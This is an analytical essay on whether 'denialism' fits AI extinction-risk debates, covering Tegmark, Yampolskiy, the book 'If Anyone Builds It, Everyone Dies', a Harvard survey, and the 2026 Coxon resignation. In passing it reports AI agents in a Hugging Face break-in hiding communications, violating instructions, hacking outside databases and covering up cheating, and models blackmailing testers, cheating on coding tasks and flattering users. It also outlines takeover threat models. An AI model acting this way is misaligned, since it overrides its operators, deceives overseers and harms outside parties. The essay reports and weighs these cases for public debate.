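The 2021 film *Don't Look Up* satirised the response to climate change. In it, scientists have a workable plan to deflect a comet, but lobbyists, politicians and celebrity gossip get in the way. Tegmark, who had recruited signatories for the open letters, wrote in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) that the satire fitted AI even better. He rewrote common replies to warnings about AI as remarks about an asteroid: there isn't one, it won't hit us for a long time, and mentioning it distracts from more pressing problems. He illustrated the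 second with Ng's 2016 quip that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Tegmark reported that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and asked readers to imagine half of all astronomers saying the same about an asteroid. But astronomers would calculate their figure from the asteroid's observed path and could improve it with a few more nights of observation, whereas the AI researchers were giving their personal judgement. Tegmark's answer to critics who focus on AI's present harms has the same weakness. Refusing to discuss an approaching asteroid on the grounds that it distracts from climate change would be silly only because the asteroid has been observed.

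He thought familiar mental biases could explain the "superintelligence denial" of the people he was criticising, without assuming that they were protecting their salaries. He also wrote that this denial was prevalent among experts on AI and AI safety. Climate denial, by contrast, is rare among climate scientists. A doubt that is common among the relevant experts is an ordinary disagreement unless someone can show that they are ignoring good evidence.

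### Denying that AI is getting better

Other writers use "AI denialism" for a different belief. The forum user C C (2025), in *The rise of AI denialism*, reposted part of an article of the same name from the magazine Big Think by Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI. Rosenberg wrote that the public believed AI was stalling, its output was "slop" and the boom was a bubble. He attributed these beliefs to denial, the first stage of grief, as society faced the prospect of losing its "cognitive supremacy" to machines.

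People could check only the first of those beliefs at the time. It looked much weaker within eight months, by which time AI agents were capable enough to break into Hugging Face. Whether the output is slop is partly a matter of taste, and whether investors have paid too much is a forecast. Rosenberg's theory about grief doesn't help to settle any of these questions, and someone may call a chatbot's essay slop because they read it and thought it was bad.

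Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, also uses "denialist" for people who underrate AI, such as journalists who portray chatbots as too unreliable for basic tasks. This meaning has little to do with Yampolskiy's. Ng, for example, expects a great deal from AI and sees almost no risk of extinction, so he counts as a sceptic in Yampolskiy's sense but not as a denialist in Rosenberg's.

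In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) replied to Rosenberg and to Ethan Mollick, a business school professor. Mollick had said on a podcast that critics who call AI a scam that will go away aren't taking part in the conversation about how to reduce its harms. Bender answered that she and others were taking part, through books, labour organising and campaigns against data centres, but rejected the premises that AI is a coherent thing and that it is inevitable. She considered the word "denialism" a way to dismiss them as frightened or badly informed.

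She is right that refusing a goal is different from denying a fact. A union can oppose a new machine without thinking it is broken. But she and other critics also make claims about what these systems can do, and evidence can still count against those claims even if they are called resistance. Mollick had invited critics to set AI the hardest tests they could. Bender declined on the grounds that it isn't her job to do companies' testing for them. That is a reasonable choice about how to spend her time, but it gives up a chance to show that the systems fail.

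Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) also objects to Rosenberg's label, arguing that it excuses people from engaging with their critics: "You just point, declare victory, and move on." Diethelm and McKee's advice not to debate denialists has the same effect when the label is wrong.

### The comparisons feature by feature

The table shows how well each comparison fits. The third column compares alarmed experts to climate contrarians, and the fourth compares dismissive experts to climate deniers.

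| Feature | Climate denial | Alarmed experts | Dismissive experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of consensus | About 97% of climate scientists disagree with the deniers | Not fitting: no consensus rejects the danger | Not fitting: no consensus considers catastrophe likely |
| Body of observations | Deniers reject a mass of measurements | Not fitting: no measurements show that future AI will be safe | Not fitting: no measurements show that it will be catastrophic |
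| Tested models | Deniers reject models that have passed tests | Disputed: they reject no tested model, but rely on untested ones | Not fitting: there is no tested model to reject |
| Official assessment | Deniers contradict the IPCC | Not fitting: both AI bodies take loss of control seriously | Disputed: the safety report records their view, but the UN panel stresses the danger |
| Who profits from delay | Fossil fuel companies | Disputed: alarm may delay rules on present harms, but most alarmed experts want regulation | Fitting: companies that want light rules |
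| Who bears the cost of error | Mostly the public | Disputed: developers, but also people who would have benefited from AI | Disputed: the public, but also the developers |
| Tactics used | Fake experts, selective evidence, impossible demands | Disputed | Disputed |

The comparison clearly fits only companies. An AI company that wants light rules gains from every year governments wait, as oil companies did. But this doesn't show that an individual such as LeCun holds his view for that reason.

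The entries describe typical members of each group. Georgia Tech professor Mark Riedl told VentureBeat that people concerned about existential risk range from those who think AI has already crossed a threshold to those who are waiting to see. Anyone who claims that catastrophe is certain or impossible goes beyond the official assessments.

In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, three of five experts answered no. Five people are too few to represent a field, but the split is much closer than one would expect among climate scientists on the cause of global warming. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presents the division among experts as a sign that AI is in an early, "alchemy-like" state. That may be a good reason for caution, but it is a poor basis for accusations of denial, because a field in that state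 has few established findings to deny.

Official opinion on AI risk has also changed direction, whereas the IPCC became steadily surer that people were warming the planet. Yampolskiy recounts that in 2009 a panel set up by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. By 2025 the safety report found experts divided. An expert who warned of catastrophe in 2009 was therefore much closer to being a contrarian than one who gives the same warning today, although the argument may not have changed.

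Tactics are hard to classify because the same behaviour can be a trick or a fair argument. Yampolskiy wants developers to prove that their AI will be safe whatever its capabilities and however long people use it. He likens this to proving that a particular pit bull is safe with everyone, which he calls impractical. Since he thinks nobody can meet this demand, it looks like the impossible expectations on Diethelm and McKee's checklist. However, regulators also expect drug companies to show that their products are safe, but they accept clinical trials, which companies can carry out.

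Pinker, one of Baum's suspected cases in 2018, is still arguing about superintelligence. The blogger Alexander reports in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker declined a public debate and set out his arguments in writing instead. One was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, since any system is good at some problems and not others and must learn about the world by observation. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that some later version will surpass people. Pinker could agree that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and still doubt that a later version will surpass people.

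The two men were answering each other, which Anderson's fossil sceptic never did. Alexander's wish to watch Pinker "squirm" on a stage isn't evidence of anything, but he also claims that Pinker has thought further progress implausible at each step since 2019. If that is accurate, Pinker has a bad track record, which is better evidence against him than any comparison with climate sceptics.

### Can anyone deny a forecast?

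The same objection applies to both comparisons. Someone who denies that the planet has warmed must explain away thermometer records, satellite data and melting ice, whereas AI catastrophe is still a forecast.

The objection needs some refinement, since people can deny forecasts too. Astronomers predict a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, and anyone who rejected that prediction would be denying well-supported science. Much of climate science also consists of forecasts, which deserve belief because they come from theories that have passed tests. As Baum pointed out, climate projections rest on the way greenhouse gases trap heat, which a simple laboratory experiment can demonstrate. Forecasts about superintelligence rest on ideas about intelligence, which is much harder to reduce to simple laws, so he thought specialists were less likely to reach a consensus about it.

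Alarmed experts have arguments rather than a tested theory. Tegmark relies on I. J. Good's argument that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This explains how progress could accelerate, but not how fast or for how long. Yampolskiy argues that even if developers could prevent every accident, someone might build a dangerous AI out of malice, and he thinks this makes denial "scientifically unsound". His argument shows that AI can do harm, which few dismissive experts would dispute, but not that it could kill everyone.

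Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community offers them "no standard argument to respond to". They aren't neutral, since they published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and critics tell them the company's work will destroy the world. Still, climate contrarians do have a standard statement to dispute, in the IPCC reports. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the essay's insistence on empirical evidence. The commenter has a point, because reasoning alone can show that a danger is possible, though not whether the chance is 10% or one in 10 million.

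Alarmed experts can reply that the first clear evidence of danger might be the catastrophe itself. That may justify acting on weak evidence, but it doesn't make doubting that evidence a form of denial. It also leaves open what action to take. In 2023 Hinton called AI a bigger threat than climate change and said it was "not at all clear what you should do" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). By contrast, governments that want to slow global warming know they need to cut emissions.

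### What the incidents of 2026 change

In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) treats recent reports about AI's destructive power as a reason to be afraid and regulate aggressively. The best-known case is the Hugging Face break-in. Breakthrough Journal reports that the AI agents communicated secretly on message boards, violated their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating.

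These are observations, and they bring some claims within Yampolskiy's stricter category. In 2025 a person could reasonably have doubted that AI agents would attack an outside company during a test, but doubting it now means rejecting a documented event. LeCun and Ng both accept that it happened and disagree with the alarmed experts about what it means, so the label still doesn't fit them.

The break-in does weaken one of LeCun's older arguments. In a Facebook post that Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun wrote that building a robot that destroys everything in its path to fetch a coffee would take "extremely talented engineers" who were also "extremely stupid and careless" and left out obvious safeguards. He meant safeguards in the robot's objective, whereas he blames the break-in on leaky containment. Even so, by his own explanation, engineers talented enough to build very capable agents were careless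 about containing them.

The two writers in Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. That is a fair criticism of people who talk about machine desires, but it doesn't answer Hinton or Tegmark. Tegmark fears a competent machine with the wrong goals, whether or not it is conscious. The two writers agree that software needn't be autonomous to do terrible damage, so the disagreement is narrower than their title suggests. They differ mainly on whether such failures could grow into something people can't reverse, which the break-in doesn't settle.

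More incidents wouldn't necessarily settle it either. Suppose companies run 100 times as many agents next year and the share that misbehave falls by half. The number of incidents will rise 50-fold even though agents have become more reliable. Climate scientists have temperature records that go back many decades, so they don't have to judge the trend from a few hot summers. The equivalent for AI would be a count of test runs and serious violations for every new model, collected in the same way each time. It would be evidence against people who kept promising that engineers would fix the problem if violations became more frequent or more serious as models improved, and evidence against the alarmed experts if violations became steadily rarer and milder.

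## A book that claims near-certainty and asks for a worldwide halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone and that governments must stop all attempts to build one, without waiting for years of incident counts. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. Their book became a New York Times bestseller, and its reception shows how some readers reacted to an unhedged warning and an extreme demand.

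### The thesis, the demand and the refusal to soften them

The "it" in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* means "sufficiently powerful AI", as the computer scientist Aaronson explains in a blog post of the same name about a draft of the book. The thesis covers AI that companies build with anything like today's methods, and the argument for it has four steps.

1. Engineers don't write a modern AI's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers.
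2. Training favours systems that pursue goals effectively, but nobody can predict which goals they will end up with. Evolution shaped people to have children, and they also came to love ice cream.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would want resources that people need to live, and would defeat anyone who tried to stop it.
4. Engineers can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone. The methods must then work the first time on AI that isn't.

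The near-certainty applies to what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence. A person who is 95% sure that building one would lead to catastrophe, and thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will build one, should put the overall risk at 57%.

Under *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, member countries would ban superintelligence, and a new agency would monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about 20 years to perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training computation above which European law puts extra duties on AI developers. Only members could own larger clusters, and members would have to help stop other countries from building superintelligence, or at least not interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares call their numbers guesses, but advise against smaller first steps because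 they think the situation is already out of control. MIRI's governance researchers also proposed a halt to dangerous advances (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

More than a year before the book came out, MIRI (2024) explained why it would not soften its message. It said that many other groups already gave a milder version in public while their staff privately agreed with MIRI, that audiences can tell when someone is managing them, and that only the full message would motivate drastic laws. MIRI accepted that people might discount it for a while. It also didn't expect to persuade most of the AI experts whom officials would recognise as such, and didn't think it needed to, even though expert agreement is one of the signs of credibility that officials rely on most.

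### What the reviewers objected to

In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Max Tegmark called it "the most important book of the decade". Marcus mentioned both verdicts in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* and placed the truth somewhere in between.

Some reviewers objected to the argument itself. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker called the authors earnest but "just wrong" and said they had failed to make a scientific case. Two complaints from people close to the AI safety community are more damaging, because these reviewers had less reason to want the book to fail. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing and said they didn't fully explain their premises. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says its writer had looked forward to a clear account of why experts are worried and was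 disappointed.

Others thought the danger was real but the authors were too sure of it. Marcus wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that things were "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". The title of a Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), suggests a way to test their confidence. If the thesis holds only if the authors are right on all three questions, and a reader gives each an independent 80% chance, she should be only 51% sure of the thesis. To be 95% sure, she would need to be about 98% sure on each.

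Yudkowsky's track record also counts against such confidence. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". A commenter on a forum copy of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* says that he expected a small group to write a self-improving AI, and that he mocked neural networks, the approach that later succeeded. Goldman would count these errors against him. But Yudkowsky was also among the first to take superintelligence seriously, and Shariatmadari notes that someone can be overconfident "and still be right".

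Fewer reviewers concentrated on the remedy. Steven Levy wrote in Wired that the book's proposals seemed even less likely to happen than the extinction they were meant to prevent. That criticism concerns the plan's chances, and the danger could be real even if no government would ever agree to a halt. Grace Byron, in a Washington Post review that the Las Vegas Review-Journal also ran as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, called the book's instructions vague. The draft treaty is much more specific and includes chip limits and voting rules.

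Reviewers disagreed about the book's style. Transformer's *Book Review* called it "a chore to read", while Anjana Ahuja found it "surprisingly readable" in her selection of the year's best science books for The Guardian. Style is weak evidence of the authors' reliability when careful readers differ this much about it.

Reviewers also disagreed about the authors' credentials. Yudkowsky is self-taught, and in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) wrote that he had gained influence through "blogging and fanfiction". Byron called both men "certainly experts in their field". In *The end is nigh*, Ball (2025) disliked the book but said Yudkowsky couldn't be ignored, partly because he had helped introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder. This shows that Yudkowsky has been influential, but it doesn't show that he is right.

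### Who endorsed it

The endorsers included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the geneticist George Church. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes how he and Yudkowsky collected endorsements. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through friends of friends, such as Bernanke and Church, also mostly responded well. Famous strangers seldom replied, and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Most elected officials also declined, though some praised the book privately.

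Soares concedes that the evidence is partly filtered. Even if he had picked the seven security professionals at random, the true share who would give strong praise could be anywhere from about 36% to 92%. Endorsements are also as hard to interpret as signatures on an open letter. Soares says some of these readers mainly thought that people should be discussing the issue, which doesn't require believing that extinction is nearly certain. The list is good evidence that eminent people outside AI take the subject seriously, but weak evidence for the book's thesis.

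### Can anyone test the thesis?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that science requires falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments", according to a CNN story on Scripps News.

In their essay on "unfalsifiable stories of doom", Barnett and colleagues had already likened the book's method to theology. They say that a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives should predict something about existing systems, and that the book's theory doesn't. They don't expect the book's authors to produce a murderous superintelligence as proof.

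In their online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares do cite existing AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users. They say this is what one would expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviors are all very human. If such incidents are 80% likely when AIs have alien drives and 60% likely when they have merely picked up human faults, seeing them should raise the odds of alien drives by only a third.

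The authors also give little weight to chatbots' friendliness, because companies train them to sound friendly. That is reasonable, but a theory that fits friendly and hostile behaviour equally well gains no support from either.

Barnett and colleagues partly undermine their own charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. They say the theory would "most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict this, it is falsifiable, and they are offering evidence against it. Their complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares always interpret new evidence as compatible with their views is more persuasive.

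A commenter on the essay replies that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so their absence today proves little. The commenter adds that when researchers produce dangerous behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the test as artificial. Both points are fair, but they explain why evidence is scarce rather than provide it.

In reply, the book offers a comparison with chess. An amateur who plays Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. Soares applies the same reasoning to how an AI would kill everyone. Khlaaf objects that nuclear facilities aren't connected to the public internet. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a lethal virus to building Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. Soares answers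 that a superintelligence could start "from almost nothing" and make its own weapons.

The chess comparison shows that such a prediction can be reasonable. But people are confident about Stockfish because it has beaten so many opponents, and no superintelligence has a track record.

The draft treaty also defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. By that definition, a superintelligence could kill everyone, so Khlaaf's and Xing's objections become reasons to doubt that anyone could build one. The quarrel over invasive species had a similar problem, because one definition of the term already included harm.

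The book contains a detailed story of how extinction might happen, but *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that the story "isn't a prediction", so it would be unfair to hold the authors to the details. A story that depends on ten independent events, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of coming true.

The fourth step of the argument is easier to test. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, in which it can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, so engineers will have chances to find and fix faults. They note that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this gradual development to raising dragons, which will roast their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow. The Hugging Face break-in, eight months after the essay, fits both accounts, because engineers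 had not fixed a serious fault in time, but people survived and could learn from it. If faults that engineers fix in one generation of models keep returning in more capable ones, that will be evidence against Barnett and colleagues' view.

### What changed at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares summarised the book at Harvard in a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, of the physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered beforehand. The audience also asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

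Participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similar if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The table shows how the 89 people who completed both surveys changed their answers. One of them had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
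|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| All | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change look bigger than it was. These figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, so the median jumped 20 points when the middle answer moved up one range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants didn't change their answer.

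The groups at either end are tiny. Nine newcomers raised their estimates and two experts lowered theirs. None of the ten experts raised their estimates, but as many as 28% of similar people might. Participants also rated their own familiarity, and did so only after the event.

The attendees chose to come, so people who thought the idea absurd were probably missing, and the results can't show how they would have reacted. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey can't be matched to a second. If the least impressed were the most likely to skip the second survey, the measured average change is too high.

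The study also had no control group. Kestin and Soares could have surveyed similar people twice with no talk in between, or before and after a talk by a dismissive expert such as LeCun. If LeCun's audience had lowered its estimates by six points, the most likely explanation would be that audiences tend to follow the speaker. Without such a comparison, the rise could have come from the argument, from Soares's manner, or from people feeling that a higher answer was expected.

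The share of participants who felt very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%, and newcomers' confidence rose the most. The paper treats this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but people swayed by a fluent speaker would also feel surer. Soares was the speaker and a co-author, so he had a stake in the result. The paper lists most of these limits.

### Do blunt claims help or hurt the moderates?

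Alarmed experts disagree about whether Yudkowsky and Soares help their cause. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, incrementalists think a cautious message keeps them on good terms with academics, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might rise up against AI if somebody made the case plainly. As the review points out, each side believes the message it considers true is also the more persuasive one.

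Soares and one of the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill, drew opposite lessons from the governor's veto of it. The bill would have required AI companies, more or less, to file annual safety reports. The drafter told Soares that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was too mild, because someone who believed that everyone was about to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He thought politicians who noticed the mismatch would suspect another motive, such as protecting large companies from competition. He admits that the veto fits both views.

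His evidence for speaking bluntly is mostly anecdotal. At a dinner with an elected official, the boldest warning from the other guests was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping people out, and that this could start within three years. The SB 1047 drafter later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what people in Washington would accept. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had made two videos about AI risk, decided it had been "circling the big idea" and made its third about the book (80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*).

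The evidence on the other side is no stronger. When Soares wrote, no member of Congress who had privately praised the book would endorse it publicly, so bluntness had not yet made the position safe to hold in public. In the climate experiment, a scientist lost credibility by backing a controversial policy, and a worldwide halt is far more controversial than a nuclear power station. Marche's comparison with Scientology might also have put readers off more moderate experts who are alarmed about AI, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

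A commenter on *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, a forum post about the range of policies that people consider acceptable, discussed the slogan "defund the police". Some campaigners may have used it to make smaller reforms look moderate, but others may have meant it. MIRI says it means its demand for a worldwide halt, so accusing it of a bad tactic overlooks part of its reason for speaking. But a backlash could still hurt moderates even if MIRI is sincere.

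Some of the book's defenders are less certain than its authors. *The title is reasonable* argues that the book's title is probably true and expresses annoyance at readers who treated it as a breach of good practice. In the comments, one reader objected to the authors' level of confidence, while another comment called the book probably good on balance.

Even Yudkowsky and Soares choose what to emphasise. Arc reports, citing the critic Émile Torres, that they still want people to build a safe superintelligence eventually but play this down in the book to gain allies for a halt. MIRI wasn't hiding this aim, which it had stated in a footnote to its 2024 strategy. But playing down a divisive belief to keep a coalition together is much like what the incrementalists recommend.

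Each side may be right about its own audience. The incrementalists need academics and companies to keep talking to them. MIRI is trying to reach politicians and voters, and has accepted that it won't win over most recognised AI experts. In a June 2026 poll, American voters preferred required safeguards to a ban, which suggests that MIRI hadn't yet won them over either. The poll can't show whether the book had moved voters closer to MIRI's position, because that would require answers to the same question from before the book was published in September 2025.

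## The September 2026 resignation of an AI researcher and how it was reported

A year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X that drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He had no Nobel prize or bestselling book, so reporters who took him seriously did so mainly because he had worked inside both companies.

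### A week in September

Hours before Coxon posted, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes him as "honestly not sure". In his thread of Tuesday 8 September, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes the thread at length.

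Two senior colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said he was writing in a personal capacity, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

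On 9 September Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god", as Philip Ball recounts in Prospect. Coxon soon told Anderson Cooper on CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, but that he feared a future system that could improve itself faster than people could supervise it.

Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for fellow senators, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). On 10 September, Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had rejected the warning. Two days later Dario Amodei, Coxon's former boss, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. On 13 September Coxon told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg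 that AI staff were "genuinely frightened" (The News International, *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*, 2026). A former Google DeepMind employee gave a similar warning the next day, according to CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026).

In early October, David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's products, left the company and blamed its culture. Around the same time, Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, put the chance that everyone will die at 50%. Both accounts come from MK.ru's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Guardian.

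### How the claims ran together

These people made different claims with different deadlines.

| Speaker | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon, in his thread | People who build AI believe it could kill everyone | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | The chance that it will is more than 10% | September 2036 |
| Hinton | Hubinger's estimate is "not unreasonable" | September 2036 |
| Coxon, on the BBC | There is "a strong chance" of it unless development slows | The near term |
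| Irving | The chance is 50% | None given, but actions in the next 2 to 10 years will decide |

Reporters often merged the first two rows. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) said an Anthropic "whistleblower" had put the risk at more than 10% by the next football World Cup, in the summer of 2030. That combines Hubinger's number, Coxon's deadline and a description that fits only Coxon. If the risk were spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by then. The phrase "within the decade", which several outlets used, makes this mistake easy because it can mean either by 2030 or within ten years.

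MK.ru attributed the 10% estimate to "anthropologists", apparently a mistranslation of the name of Hubinger's employer. A reader of that article would reasonably conclude that anthropologists, as well as AI researchers, had studied the question and agreed.

Hinton's remark also lost context as it was repeated. Derbyshire had asked him about a number that was already in the news, and Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Someone who believes that might call 3% or 30% "not unreasonable" too. His answer is evidence that he doesn't find the figure absurd, but it isn't an independent estimate.

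### Insider, junior, whistleblower

Most early coverage treated inside access as the main sign of credibility. Axios put "insiders" in its headline and compared the warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison explains why people were alarmed, but Hubinger had no equivalent of the test flights and crash records that a Boeing safety chief would have.

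Sanders also appealed to expertise on Newsnight, where, according to Ball, he said you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were worried, and cited Hinton's Nobel prize. Ball replied that Hinton also makes claims about AI and consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists. That is a fair warning against treating a Nobel laureate as an authority on everything, though a scientist who is wrong about consciousness can still be right about controlling AI.

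Detractors pointed to Coxon's age, rank, length of service and friends. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* called him an "entry-level employee" who had become a whistleblower suspiciously fast, but also said he had spent about three years at OpenAI. Townhall's *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'* (2026) reported that he had received scholarships from non-profits whose donors oppose AI, and that his resignation coincided with an exclusive in the Wall Street Journal. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry who doesn't share Coxon's forecast, called the "entry-level" label absurd and said that people who described Coxon as a Democratic operative had no real evidence.

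Accounts differed even on an easily checked fact, how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Townhall said around two months, The Daily Wire said five at most, and Coxon himself said four. Marcus suspected that some of the false figures came from an inaccurate profile written by AI. Admirers exaggerated Coxon's seniority, as in the headline of Italiano (2026), *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*. Ball, by contrast, called both Coxon and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers", although Hubinger leads a research area.

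The scholarships and the timing suggest that Coxon had sympathetic contacts and may have planned his publicity, but not that he lied about his colleagues. He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to argue that he was trying to raise the company's value.

Townhall set Coxon against Jensen Huang without applying the same test to him. Huang called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense" and said that companies gain by frightening their customers. His own company, Nvidia, sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Huang and several others who dismissed Coxon's warning are also insiders, so readers can't use inside access to decide whom to believe about the future, though it is more useful for judging narrower claims.

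### What colleagues believe

Coxon heard first-hand what his Anthropic colleagues said at work. He told WIRED that they called the next year or two "crunch time". The Turkish account *Eski Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon BBC'ye konuştu* reports that he told the BBC some staff were thinking of buying land because they feared instability. According to iDNES.cz's *Příběh mužem který odešel z Anthropiku, aby svět varoval před AI*, Coxon says he revealed no company secrets and only said publicly what researchers discuss in private.

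Outsiders are unlikely to hear such conversations, so Ball's general rule that working in the industry makes commentators less reliable can't be right here. Marcus accepted Coxon as a witness to his colleagues' thinking and counted Hubinger's reply as corroboration. He added that OpenAI's chief scientist had said something similar.

The phrase "the people building AI" is still too broad. Coxon wrote in the thread that many at OpenAI have "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is hard to reconcile with an earnest belief that the technology could kill them.

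The BBC found more dissent when it spoke to several people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of its report. Some responded to the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated because they lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

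Readers can't verify laughter attributed to an unnamed source. The most informative comment was on the record, from Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years and now runs a safety research company. He said that people joked partly because the idea that AI would kill everyone was so old and hadn't just occurred to staff the previous week. His explanation makes the thread less startling, but it also supports Coxon's claim that insiders had been discussing the danger among themselves.

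Coxon and the former colleague who disagreed with him could both be reporting honestly. Suppose half of a company's staff are worried about AI, and everyone has 80% of their conversations about it with people who share their view. A worried employee will then hear worry in 80% of those conversations, and an unworried one in 20%. Marks's remark about senior staff has the same weakness, and the people who joined Anthropic earliest may have been worried before they became senior.

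An anonymous survey of staff at both companies would be much better evidence than any of these witnesses' accounts. It would also fill a gap in the AI Impacts surveys, whose organisers say they reach too few employees of the leading companies.

### What the systems have done

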